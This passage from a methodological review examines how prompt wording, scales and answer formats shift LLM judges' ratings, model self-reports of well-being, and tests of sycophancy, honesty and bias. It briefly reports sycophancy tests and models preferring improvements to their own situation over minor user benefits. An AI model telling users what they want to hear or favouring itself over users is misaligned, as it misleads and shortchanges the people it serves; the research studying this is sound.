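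Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt explained each anchor and added scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples. Most of the improvement came from the −3 to +3 scale, on which their judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average after conversion to a 1 to 7 range. The examples were sentences that people had rated consistently and close to an anchor. A prompt for the −3 to +3 scale could therefore show a harmless sentence rated −3, which is hard to reconcile with reading 0 as "not toxic".

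The middle prompt contained three examples but raised agreement by only 0.006, so a few examples were not enough. The longest prompt made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them fixed the centred scale. Short labels alone probably would not have fixed it, because Jo and colleagues labelled the lowest point "not toxic" and their models' toxicity ratings still moved upwards on centred scales.

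Choosing a scale that starts at 0 or 1 is simpler than adding guidance to the prompt. When the centred scale is excluded, changing the scale moved the average toxicity rating from Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges by only 0.07 points, which leaves little for a longer prompt to correct.

### Instructions about the form of the answer

A model also has to report its judgement with the labels the prompt specifies. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested this on 20 instruction-tuned open models, using multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro. They labelled the same options with letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals, and told the model to reply with only the label. They counted a reply as correct only if it matched the right label exactly.

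| MMLU accuracy, averaged over models | Numbers | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction and the options | 63.1% | 42.2% | 32.6% |
| With the instruction but blank options | 23.3% | 13.9% | 13.0% |

The row for blank options helps explain the differences. When the options were blank, a model that always replied with a valid label would have been right about 25% of the time, so accuracy of 13% or 14% means that many replies contained no valid label. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, 99% of replies were valid with number labels, 51% with letters and 44% with Roman numerals. Models often answered with an ordinary number when the prompt asked for another kind of label.

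Removing the instruction lowered MMLU accuracy by a further 1.9 percentage points with numbers, 5.7 with letters and 10.8 with Roman numerals, averaged over the 17 models in this comparison. The drop for letters was not statistically significant. Adding three worked examples to the instruction raised the share of valid replies on MMLU-Pro to 58% for letters and 56% for Roman numerals, but these gains were not statistically significant either.

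The strict scoring exaggerates these results. Two Phi-3 models scored 0% or almost 0% with letters and about 64% with numbers on the same MMLU questions. They almost certainly gave many correct answers in the wrong form. A program that accepted equivalent replies would have recorded a much smaller effect, as Hua and colleagues found for other benchmarks.

All the models were also open and compressed to save memory, and many were small. Larger models were not always less sensitive to the kind of label, though. Accuracy varied across the three kinds by only 1.2 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by 72.2 points for one of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

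In the version of their paper published in 2026, Lim and Lim attribute the failures partly to how models split text into tokens and to habits learned in training. They avoided formats such as JSON because these could hide a failure to follow the instruction. An evaluator who wants to prevent that failure can use such a format. Most rating scales already use ordinary numbers, the labels these models handled best, so the clearest lesson for evaluators is to keep using numbers and to specify the form of the reply.

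### When the model keeps its own definition

Models train on many texts about toxicity, so a model has a notion of the concept before it receives a prompt. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how far a prompt can change that notion. Nine models labelled texts from five collections of social media posts, gaming chat, news comments and forum comments. Each collection had its own definition of toxicity, hate speech or offensive language. The first prompts gave only the name of the concept, and later ones added the collection's definition, four examples, or both.

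The added guidance corrected only 34.8% of the models' original errors, and only 20.8% of the errors they made with a stated confidence above 90 on a scale of 0 to 100. These figures may overstate how much the models learned, because the task had only two labels and any change to a wrong answer made it right.

Guidance also turned some correct answers into errors. Correcting a third of the errors would by itself have raised accuracy from 80.3% to about 87%, but the definition raised it only to 82.0%. No other kind of guidance did better on average.

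Definitions did affect the models' judgements. Casanova and colleagues swapped in definitions from other collections, some much narrower or broader than the correct one. With narrow definitions of hate speech, the share of texts the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With a broad definition of toxic behaviour in games, it was 13 points too high. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition.

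The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so researchers can't use it to detect that they have supplied the wrong one. One incorrect definition gave 82.6% accuracy, slightly higher than the correct ones. The human labels may not have followed the official definitions closely. If so, some of the models' "errors" would be disagreements with the annotators rather than failures to follow the prompt.

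Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found a stronger form of this resistance. They gave 13 judges new safety policies, such as one under which sexual content no longer counts as unsafe, but the judges mostly kept applying their default standard of safety. Adding facts to the prompt was more effective. When a prompt explained recent slang or events that a judge was unlikely to know, the judge's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 0.06 on average.

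These results suggest that guidance can more easily supply information a model lacks than replace a definition it already has. Replacing a definition is probably harder the more the new one differs from the old, which would explain why the models in the toxicity experiment partly adopted the new definition.

Before rating anything, a researcher can check whether a model's idea of toxicity matches a collection's definition. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used text-comparison programs to measure how similar the explanation was to the definition. Within a collection, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41. That is too weak to choose a model on this basis alone, but the test takes only a few prompts and needs no human labels.

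### Ratings that cluster in the middle

When a prompt asks directly for a number, models often give the middle one. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to play consumers and rate how likely they were to buy a product from 1 to 5 in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. The models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people answered 4 or 5. Changing the prompt to encourage higher answers brought the spread of ratings slightly closer to that of people, but the ratings then reflected people's product preferences less accurately.

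Another approach is to tell the model how often each score should occur. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Some prompts gave the expected distribution of marks, such as about 25% of essays earning the top grade. Others also warned that language models tend to give marks too close to the average. The researchers combined these options with different amounts of rubric and different ways of reasoning to make 27 prompts for each of three models.

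The type of guidance that mattered most depended on the model. The amount of rubric accounted for 57% of the variation in Gemini 3 Flash's error between prompts. The way of reasoning accounted for 35% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude Opus 4.6. Information about the distribution had a clear effect only for Claude, where it accounted for 24%. These shares are rough because each comes from only 27 prompts.

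More guidance did not reliably make scores more accurate. At one university, both the most accurate and the least accurate combination of model and prompt included the full rubric. At another, the most accurate combination had no rubric. The least accurate combination at each university did worse than giving every essay the average mark. Corsi and colleagues identified the most and least accurate combinations using the same essays they used to measure the error, so the gaps would probably be smaller on new essays.

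### Letting the model answer in words

Maier and colleagues also tried not asking for a number. The model answers in ordinary language, and a separate program converts the answer into a rating. Their method has five steps:

1. The prompt gives the model a consumer's details, such as age and income, shows it a product and asks how likely it is to buy it.
2. The model replies briefly in words, for example that it would probably buy the product because it is easy to use.
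3. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, processes the reply and five anchor statements. These run from a statement that a purchase is unlikely, for 1, to a statement that it is likely, for 5.
4. The program measures how similar the reply is to each anchor statement.
5. It converts the similarities into a probability for each rating.

If s(r) is the similarity between the reply and the anchor for rating r, and m is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability is

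P(r) = (s(r) − m) / Σ (s(k) − m),

where k runs from 1 to 5. Suppose the similarities are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.61. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.11, which add up to 0.30. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0, 0.07, 0.17, 0.40 and 0.37, and an average rating of about 4.1.

Without the subtraction, all five probabilities would be close to 0.2 and the average would be 3.1. Embedding models give fairly similar lists of numbers even to opposite answers, such as that a purchase is very likely or very unlikely, so the raw similarities barely distinguish the ratings. As a side effect, the subtraction always gives one rating a probability of zero.

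The researchers compared the results with 57 surveys about personal care products, answered by 9,300 people in the United States. They correlated the models' average rating of each product with people's. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at only about 0.8, so the researchers treated this as the maximum and expressed the models' correlation as a percentage of it. They also measured how closely the distribution of the models' ratings matched people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table also includes a variant in which the same model turns its written answer into a number.

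| Method | GPT-4o, correlation | GPT-4o, distribution | Gemini, correlation | Gemini, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Words, then a number from the model | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Words, then similarity to anchors | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

Matching the answers to anchor statements produced by far the most realistic distributions, but its advantage in ranking products is less certain. For Gemini, the model's own conversion of its answers did about as well. When GPT-4o saw only a written description of the product concept, not an image, asking directly for a number reached 90% of the ceiling, compared with 83% for matching.

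A realistic distribution of ratings doesn't show that the model can tell products apart. When Maier and colleagues left out the consumer's details, Gemini's ratings matched the human distribution even better but predicted people's preferences much less well. For Gemini with product images, the similarity method's match rose to 0.91, while its correlation fell to 16% of the ceiling.

That 16% is an average over six sets of anchor statements. With the best set alone, the figure was 50%, so the choice of anchors can change the conclusion. Maier and colleagues average over all six sets in their main results to reduce this dependence. They also adjusted the statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do less well on others. A new question also needs new anchors. When they wrote three sets for a question about how relevant the product was, the similarity method reached 82% of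 the ceiling, while the model's own conversion reached 91%.

The method removes some of the faults that come with numeric ratings. The model isn't shown the scale, so it can't reverse the scale's direction or favour the number 3. Its answers can still be vague or lean too far towards agreement, and the embedding model can misinterpret them.

### What guidance can cost

Guidance can change what a rating measures. In the experiment by Jo and colleagues, the rubric lowered average agreement with the political-leaning labels from 0.56 to 0.51, and agreement fell for every model and scale. Those labels described the news outlet that published a sentence, not the sentence itself, so the rubric may have made the ratings worse, or it may have made them reflect the sentence more closely. Either way, ratings made with and without the rubric are not interchangeable.

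More detail in the prompt can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges decide whether answers to difficult questions were correct, and supplied the right answer each time. Wrong answers marked as correct made up 81.3% of the judges' mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy hardly changed.

Suppose a judge with either prompt makes 35 mistakes in 1,000 answers, which is close to the average in the experiment. With the short prompt, it wrongly accepts about 28 answers and wrongly rejects 7, so the tested model's score is about 2 percentage points too high. With the long prompt, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The long prompt gives the more accurate score, but a developer who switched from the short prompt to the long one between two versions of a model could mistake the lower score for a decline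 in the model.

Telling a model what distribution of scores to expect carries a similar risk. A model told that a quarter of essays earn the top grade may give that grade to a quarter of the essays from an unusually weak class.

Rated examples in a prompt can shift a model's ratings towards the examples' scores. If all three examples in a toxicity prompt have scores of 4 or 5, the model may give high scores more often, or give a 4 to any comment that shares a topic with an example. Jo and colleagues left examples out of their experiment because the choice and order of examples could have affected the ratings. Selecting examples automatically doesn't guarantee good ones; when Casanova and colleagues used a program to choose them, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.7% to 72.3%.

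Researchers can check for this pull by rating the same items with a second set of examples that illustrates the same points on the scale. They should also keep the examples out of the test. Vaugrante and Hagendorff set aside 79 toxicity sentences for this purpose, so no judge rated a sentence whose score it had already been given.

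## Ratings a model gives about itself, and tests of its conduct

A model's ratings of itself are the hardest to check, because there is no agreed right answer to compare them with. The prompt is also part of the situation the model is describing. If a model reports greater well-being when the prompt also gives it a small task, the task may have changed how the model picks a number, or it may have changed whatever the rating is meant to measure.

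Researchers can still test whether the ratings stay stable under changes that shouldn't matter, and whether they fit the model's behaviour. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) did both in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They ask how researchers could measure well-being in language models if models had it, without claiming that they do. They argue that when several independent measures agree, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. Self-ratings can count as one of those measures only if the model has preferences it can detect in itself, understands the questions and tries to answer accurately, and the study assumes all three.

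### A well-being questionnaire with irrelevant additions

The psychologist Carol Ryff developed the Ryff scale in the late 1980s. It covers six qualities: autonomy, control over one's surroundings, personal growth, relationships, purpose in life and self-acceptance. Tagliabue and Dung used the 42-statement version and adapted the statements that assume a human life. For example, a statement about enjoying conversations with family and friends became "I value engaging in mutual and thoughtful exchanges with others".

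Models answered from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). A program then reversed 21 of the 42 ratings so that a higher total means greater reported well-being. Totals can range from 42 to 294.

Each model completed the questionnaire 20 times per condition at a temperature of 0.7, with every statement in a separate conversation. The baseline prompt contained only the instructions, the scale and the statement. The other prompts added one of the following:

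- an instruction to return the answer in a code block, the format that chatbots use to display programs
- an instruction to end every sentence with a random mathematical symbol
- an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word
- a dialogue in which two people admit to self-doubt, with a request to rate from 1 to 10 how suitable it is for a newspaper
- an instruction to assume a dislike of cats

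| Model | Baseline | Code block | Symbols | Emoji | Dialogue | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 70B | 160.7 | 165.2 | 173.4 | 182.9 | 167.3 | 154.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170.3 | 190.6 | 172.2 | 175.0 | 202.2 | 198.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 177.7 | 204.0 | 194.1 | 199.1 | 198.7 | 195.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210.0 | 212.6 | 194.4 | – | 253.1 | 235.7 |

Opus 4's average total rose from 177.7 to 204.0 when it had to answer in a code block, and Sonnet 3.7's rose from 210.0 to 253.1 after the dialogue. These increases average 0.6 and 1.0 points per statement across 42 statements rated on a seven-point scale. Chance does not explain them, because under these prompts the standard deviation of the total between runs was below 5 points for Opus 4 and below 9 for Sonnet 3.7. Of the 19 comparisons with a baseline, 16 were statistically significant.

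An added code block has no bearing on purpose in life, but an added conversation about self-doubt could change people's answers too, and the experiment had no human comparison group. It also had no condition that reworded the instructions without adding anything, so the results show how extra instructions and text affect self-ratings. A plain paraphrase may have a different effect.

In preliminary tests, most of the commercial models refused to rate themselves, in some cases 80% to 100% of the time. Tagliabue and Dung attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. They kept only models whose developers had not explicitly trained them to avoid such statements, so the results don't cover models that usually refuse. Even Sonnet 3.7 refused to rate so many statements in the emoji condition that its results there were unusable, although it rated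 the same statements in every other condition.

### Do the answers form a coherent pattern?

Tagliabue and Dung concluded from the large shifts that the questionnaire had not measured one stable state. Within each condition, however, a model's answers to related statements were consistent, even though it never saw its other answers. They compare this pattern to a radio that jumps from one station to another when someone nudges the dial, and suggest that such consistency may require a stable reference point inside the model.

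Their evidence is a check on how widely the answers vary. Each quality has seven statements, and a run passes if the standard deviation of the ratings is below 2 for at least four of the six qualities. In most conditions, every run passed, and the lowest pass rate was 67%, for Hermes 3 with emoji.

However, a model can pass this check without considering the statements at all. If it gives the same answer c to all 42 statements, reversing 21 of them turns those ratings into 8 − c, and the total is

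21c + 21(8 − c) = 168.

The total is 168 whatever the value of c. The table shows the results of the check for several ways of answering, assuming each quality has three or four reversed statements.

| Way of answering | Total | Passes the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 168 | Yes |
| Always 3, or always 5 | 168 | Yes |
| Always 1, or always 7 | 168 | No |
| Randomly 3, 4 or 5 | About 168 | Yes |
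| Randomly 1 to 7 | About 168 | Sometimes |

Random ratings spread evenly from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 2. If such ratings give each quality a 50% chance of falling below the limit, about one run in three passes, but the chance that 20 runs all pass is less than one in a billion. The check therefore excludes answers scattered across the whole scale, as well as a fixed preference for 1 or 7. A model that stays near the middle can still pass, and so can one that reads the scale backwards, because reversing every answer leaves the spread unchanged.

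The baselines of Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Hermes 3 are all within 10 points of 168, a difference of less than a quarter of a point per statement, so these models may well have given mostly middling answers. Tagliabue and Dung warn that models trained to express uncertainty may give artificially neutral answers. But a total near 168 does not prove that a model mostly answered 4. A model that scored 6 on every statement about three of the qualities and 2 on every statement about the rest would also total 168, and it would pass the check. Counting the 4s in the individual answers would show whether a model mostly chose the midpoint.

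Sonnet 3.7's answers clearly did depend on the content of the statements. Its total of 253.1 after the dialogue means an average of 6.0 per statement after reversal, which it could not have reached by giving the same answer every time. The newspaper question cannot explain the rise either. If the program had sometimes recorded the newspaper rating by mistake, those ratings would have been similar for every statement and would have pulled the total towards 168.

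Even so, answers that fit what the statements say don't necessarily report an inner state. Training can give a model a character that describes itself as content and purposeful. A model speaking as that character would answer 42 separate questions consistently because the same training shapes every answer.

Tagliabue and Dung also note that the additions tended to move a model's total in one direction. All five raised the totals of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Five rises out of five are less surprising than they look, because each is measured against the same baseline. If a model's six totals fell in random order, the baseline would be the lowest, and all five additions would appear to raise the total, one time in six.

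The baseline total was the lowest or second lowest for each of the four models, so the additions probably tend to raise self-ratings. This may be because models hedge less when they also have something else to do. If so, the number of 4s should fall as the total rises.

All four models also had lower average totals at temperature 0.7 than in a single run at temperature zero. This may be because averages tend to lie closer to the middle of the scale than the most probable answers do. For example, a model that gives a statement a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4 will answer 6 at temperature zero, but its sampled answers will average about 5.2. For all four models, the average total was closer to the midpoint of 168 than the total at temperature zero was.

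### Comparing what models say with what they choose

Observing what a model does provides a check that doesn't depend on a rating scale. Tagliabue and Dung asked the three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms of letters. The letters in one room matched the model's stated interests. The other rooms held programming problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. A model with no preference would take about 25% of its letters from each room. Opus 4 took 42% from the room that matched its interests, Sonnet 4 took 55% and Sonnet 3.7 took 26%.

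In a version with rewards, models earned 20 coins for entering the room with criticism and 2 for entering the room that matched their interests. The shares fell to 33%, 25% and 19%. It is unclear how much weight this result deserves, because nobody told the models what the coins were worth, and they earned them whether or not they read anything in the room.

Sonnet 3.7 gave the highest well-being ratings in the questionnaire, but its choices in a separate experiment barely reflected its stated interests. These results are compatible because the two experiments measure different things. Together they show that high and internally consistent self-ratings don't guarantee that a model's other statements about itself will predict its behaviour.

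The models' stated interests also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked Sonnet 3.7 what it would most like to discuss "if you could select anything", AI came up as a theme 78 times in 100 replies, compared with 39 times when the question ended with "if given complete freedom". Consciousness was the most common theme in Opus 4's replies to the first question, but it was not among the ten most common when the prompt invited the model to talk about anything it liked. The researchers took topics from all three wordings when they wrote the letters, so the choice of room content did not rest on a single question.

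### How Anthropic varies its questions

Developers also publish models' self-ratings in system cards, their reports on how they tested a new model. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes roughly 50 interviews on each of 17 aspects of the model's situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. Another Claude model conducted the interviews, with instructions to vary its style, persona and follow-up questions. Mythos Preview then rated its attitude to that aspect on a seven-point scale.

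The ratings were mildly negative in 43.2% of cases, neutral in 20.9% and mildly positive in 33.8%. Only 2.1% were more extreme. These figures could reflect either moderate attitudes or a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

Anthropic also asked models to choose between an improvement to their own situation and a benefit to users. It put each choice to the model 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options. Mythos Preview departed from its most common answer 8% of the time, and no model did so more than 24% of the time.

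The context of the question mattered much more. The standard prompt introduced the question as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team. With this introduction, Mythos Preview preferred the improvement to a minor benefit for a user, such as saving several hours of work, 83% of the time. Removing the introduction lowered that rate to 59%. It also lowered Opus 4.6's rate from 80% to 47% and Sonnet 4.6's from 45% to 40%.

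A person might also answer a welfare officer differently from a stranger, so neither figure is necessarily wrong. But a researcher who tested only paraphrases of the standard prompt could conclude from the 8% that the preference was stable, and miss a shift of 24 percentage points. The three models ranked in the same order with and without the introduction, so their ranking was more robust than any of the percentages.

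A good measure should change when the question asks for something else. Anthropic had Mythos Preview choose between pairs of tasks and ranked the tasks by how often it chose them. It then tried other framings, including a casual paraphrase and questions about which task was more enjoyable or engaging. The rankings correlated between 0.73 and 0.89. The correlation with the standard ranking fell to 0.48 when the question asked which task was more helpful, so the model did not simply reproduce one ranking for every question.

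Anthropic's later *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes about 25 interviews for each of 41 questions, again with varied interviewers. Mythos 5.1 rated its situation 4.41 on average, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is highly positive. In a separate test, some interviewers steered the conversation in a positive direction and others in a negative one. The model's average rating differed by 0.69 points between the two groups.

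For comparison, the card's averages for four Claude models range from 4.38 to 4.66, a difference of 0.28. A slight bias in the interviewer could therefore affect the score more than the choice of model. The ordinary interviews are more reliable than a single conversation because they average over many styles, but averaging would not remove a bias that all the interviewers shared.

In 93.9% of its responses, Mythos 5.1 noted that it might be answering positively only because training had taught it to. Consistent answers across interviews don't rule this out, because a model trained to answer positively would do so with every interviewer, even if the questions varied. Anthropic acknowledges that character, tone and a model's awareness of being tested may all affect the results, and that it cannot yet separate these effects from welfare. The interviews also use a single seven-point scale, so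 they can't show whether a different scale would change the ratings.

A model's internal activity can provide some independent evidence. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the emotions that a judge model found in written answers with internal activity associated with those emotions. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. This activity responds to the emotions of any character in a text, including the user, so Anthropic does not treat it as evidence of experience.

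### Rewording tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

A test of conduct scores what a model does in a situation instead of asking the model about itself, but the wording of the situation can still affect the score. In a five-day project in 2026, trainee AI safety researchers tested how much wording affects scores for honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

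The researchers used two prompts to test honesty, two to test persuasion and three to test sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 kinds of variation on these prompts, from typing errors and new layouts to changes in tone and framing. Fourteen models answered each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and judge models scored the answers.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more capable models did not react less to rewording, and changes of tone or framing did not matter more than typing errors. A prompt change that made one model seem less honest might not affect another model, or the same model's sycophancy.

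Wording did seem to matter in the sycophancy test, where rewording the prompt changed almost all the models' scores more than repeating the original prompt did. Most models showed the same tendency in the other two tests, but less clearly. Many scores were already close to the top or bottom of the range, which left little room for wording to push them further.

Of the 26 variations, presenting the request as hypothetical stood out. It consistently raised sycophancy, especially among the less capable models, though a few Llama models account for much of that pattern. The finding is plausible, but with so many variations and three tests, a few results would stand out by chance.

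Each model's honesty score under a variation comes from only two prompts, each run four times. That gives eight yes-or-no verdicts, so one changed verdict moves the score by 12.5 percentage points. Some of the inconsistency between models is probably this kind of noise. More runs would reduce the noise, but two prompts would still not represent all the situations in which a model could be dishonest.

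### When new labels reverse a moral choice

Research on moral dilemmas shows how a test's design can make a model seem to have a preference it doesn't have. In an earlier study, Takemoto had models decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Each scenario described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", in which different people or animals would die. Takemoto concluded that most of the models shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

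In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) first reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B with 50,000 scenarios. When they then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model often made the opposite choice. Swapping the two labels between the outcomes also changed its apparent preferences considerably.

They also found a fault in how the original study generated its scenarios: some characteristics appeared more often under one label than the other. Suppose the outcome that saves the younger group is labelled "Case 1" in 70% of scenarios, and a model always answers "Case 1". It will save the younger group 70% of the time, and a researcher would report a strong preference for the young, although age had no effect on the model's answers. The apparent preference disappears if the younger group appears equally often under each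 label.

When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios in this way, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several of the characteristics. They conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

The same models chose accurately under all the wordings when a scenario contained no real dilemma, so they could understand the task and use the labels. The labels probably mattered more in dilemmas because neither outcome was clearly better, so a slight bias towards "Case 1" could decide the answer. Llama 2 is several generations old, and current models may be less biased. Unbalanced scenarios would still mislead a researcher about any model that favours one label.

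### Choosing, rating or answering freely

A researcher testing for bias must also decide whether the model will choose from a list, rate a statement or answer in its own words. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compared these formats on three small open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

The study used 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. In one, a boy and a girl talk to their teacher after a mathematics class, and the question is "Who is bad at math?" Some versions of a question include the information needed to answer it, and others leave it out. The models chose among the boy, the girl and "undetermined", rated their agreement with statements such as "The boy is bad at math", or answered freely. The rating scales had between 2 and 10 points, and each prompt was run ten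 times.

The answer format changed which model looked most biased. Mistral had the highest overall bias with multiple choice and the lowest with free answers. Changing the order of the options or asking models to explain their answers had smaller effects.

One reason is that models can more easily avoid committing to an answer when they respond freely. Another model sorted the free answers into the original three options, and it counted as "undetermined" not only answers that correctly said the text doesn't give the information, but also refusals and vague replies. Mistral's low score could therefore mean that it stereotypes less, or that it more often avoids naming anyone.

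When the text did not give the answer, the average bias on the rating scales was close to zero for all three models. Many ratings were near the two ends of the scale and cancelled out, so the average does not show that the models were neutral.

Merzlyakova and colleagues see this as hidden stereotyping, but acknowledge that a model may also reject a statement because nothing in the text supports it. Suppose the text gives no information about either child's mathematical ability, and a model strongly disagrees with both "the boy is bad at mathematics" and "the girl is bad at mathematics". Both answers are reasonable, but their scoring counts rejecting the statement about the girl as fully against the stereotype and rejecting the one about the boy as fully in line with it. The average score is zero, and half of the answers look strongly biased.

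The same reversal appeared in a comparison with public opinion using 158 survey questions about gender. Mistral's answers were closest to those of the American public with multiple choice and free answers, and furthest from them on the rating scales. The opposite was true for Gemma. Part of the difference arises because the formats required different calculations. With multiple choice, the researchers counted how often a model picked each option. With ratings, they averaged the model's agreement with each option and converted the averages into shares. A model that agreed fairly strongly with every option would therefore seem to spread its opinion across all of them, even if it always picked the same one in multiple choice.

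These results come from small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the format. When the formats lead to different conclusions, Merzlyakova and colleagues suggest giving most weight to the behaviour that matters in the intended use. Free answers are the more relevant test for a chatbot that writes to customers, while multiple choice is closer to the task of a system that sorts job applications into fixed categories.

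## Why a result from one model and one prompt may not generalise

Suppose a researcher has one model rate 10,000 comments with one prompt, and comments in dialect get higher toxicity ratings than similar comments in standard English. With so many comments, the result probably holds for other comments of the same kind. But the study can't show whether another model or another wording would produce the same gap, so it isn't enough to conclude that language models in general are biased against dialect.

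### Why more items do not help

The result of a study might be an average rating, a gap between two groups of texts or an accuracy score. For one model and one prompt, it can be split into four parts:

result = μ + a + b + c.

Here μ is the average result over all the models and prompts that the researcher wants the conclusion to cover. The model's average effect on the result is a, and the prompt's is b. The interaction, c, is any further effect of using this prompt with this model. If a prompt raises ratings by 0.2 points on average but by 0.5 points with one model, the interaction for that model is 0.3 points.

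Let V_model, V_prompt and V_interaction be the variances of a, b and c. If a study gives the same P prompts to each of M models and averages all the results, the variance of that average is

V_model/M + V_prompt/P + V_interaction/(MP).

The formula omits variation between items and the effect of chance, which add their own terms. It doesn't include the number of items, so rating more items reduces none of its three terms.

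Suppose the variances are 0.09 for models, 0.02 for prompts and 0.05 for the interaction. A study with one model and one prompt then has a variance of 0.09 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.16 and a standard error of √0.16 = 0.40 points. If the study compares 5,000 comments in dialect with 5,000 in standard English, and the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error from the choice of comments is only 0.03 points. Ten times as many comments would reduce it to 0.01 but leave the 0.40 unchanged. Ten prompts with the same model would lower the 0.40 only to 0.31, because all ten results come from one model and the model variance stays at 0.09.

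*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a statistical analysis of benchmarks scored by model judges, likewise calls adding items "futile" for reducing one component of the error. A study with a single design also cannot estimate the three variances, because it has no second result to compare with the first.

The formula assumes that the models are independent. If their tendencies have a correlation of r, the model term becomes V_model · (1 + (M − 1)r)/M. With three models, the term falls to a third of V_model if they are independent, but only to two thirds if r is 0.5. This is why *JudgeSense* groups its judges by company.

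### When differences between models are not error

Whether a difference between models counts as error depends on the claim. If a study reports how one named model rates comments, that model's tendency is part of what the researcher wants to measure. The table applies the illustrative variances to a study with one model and one prompt.

| Claim | Variances that count as error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
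| Language models in general | Model, prompt, interaction | 0.40 |
| Any model with this prompt | Model, interaction | 0.37 |
| This model with any suitable prompt | Prompt, interaction | 0.26 |
| This model with this prompt | None of the three | 0 |

A company that moderates comments with one model and one fixed prompt needs only the last row. It can ignore how other models behave until it replaces its model.

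Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that researchers usually choose their judges deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of models. Messing's method still adds the differences between judges to the margin of error, which makes the margin too wide for a claim about only the judges tested.

Researchers can't draw language models at random from a complete list. They test the ones they can afford or have access to, and developers keep releasing more. For a claim about language models in general, the formula therefore describes the uncertainty only if the untested models resemble the tested ones. A claim about five named models doesn't depend on that assumption.

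### How ordinary confidence intervals fail

Messing used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, to test how misleading a result from one judge and one prompt can be. Three judges each scored the matches under five prompt variants, giving 15 combinations, and Messing treated the average over all 15 as the true value. Messing then repeatedly sampled matches, calculated a 95% confidence interval from one judge and one prompt, and checked whether it contained the true value.

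The intervals worked reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time. More matches narrow the interval around the average for one judge and prompt, which may be some distance from the average for all 15.

Messing also broke down the variance of the average score on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots' replies are safe. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of it, the interaction between prompt and judge for 12.4%, and the general effect of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Changing the wording therefore affected each judge's scores differently but had little effect on the average across judges. Three judges are too few to estimate these shares precisely. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the combined share of all the terms involving judges ranged from 68% to 83%.

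On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, everything involving the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt because it didn't tell models to answer with a letter, which led to many replies so long that the software cut them off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. One faulty prompt can therefore make models look extremely sensitive to wording, as the reversed question did in the first version of *JudgeSense*.

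The error grows if researchers try several designs and report only the most favourable result. With a standard error of 0.40 points, the highest of ten independent results will be about 0.62 points above the true average. Messing cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues in which 31% of hypotheses led to wrong conclusions as the model and prompt varied. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing which configuration to use.

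### The same sentences under 120 designs

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how much the choice of model, prompt and scale changes ratings. Ten recent models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. They tested each model with three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to +3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), so each task had 120 designs, or combinations of model, prompt and scale. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence, and 15 had rated each toxicity sentence. A design's bias is its average rating minus the average human rating, expressed in points on the 1 to 7 scale.

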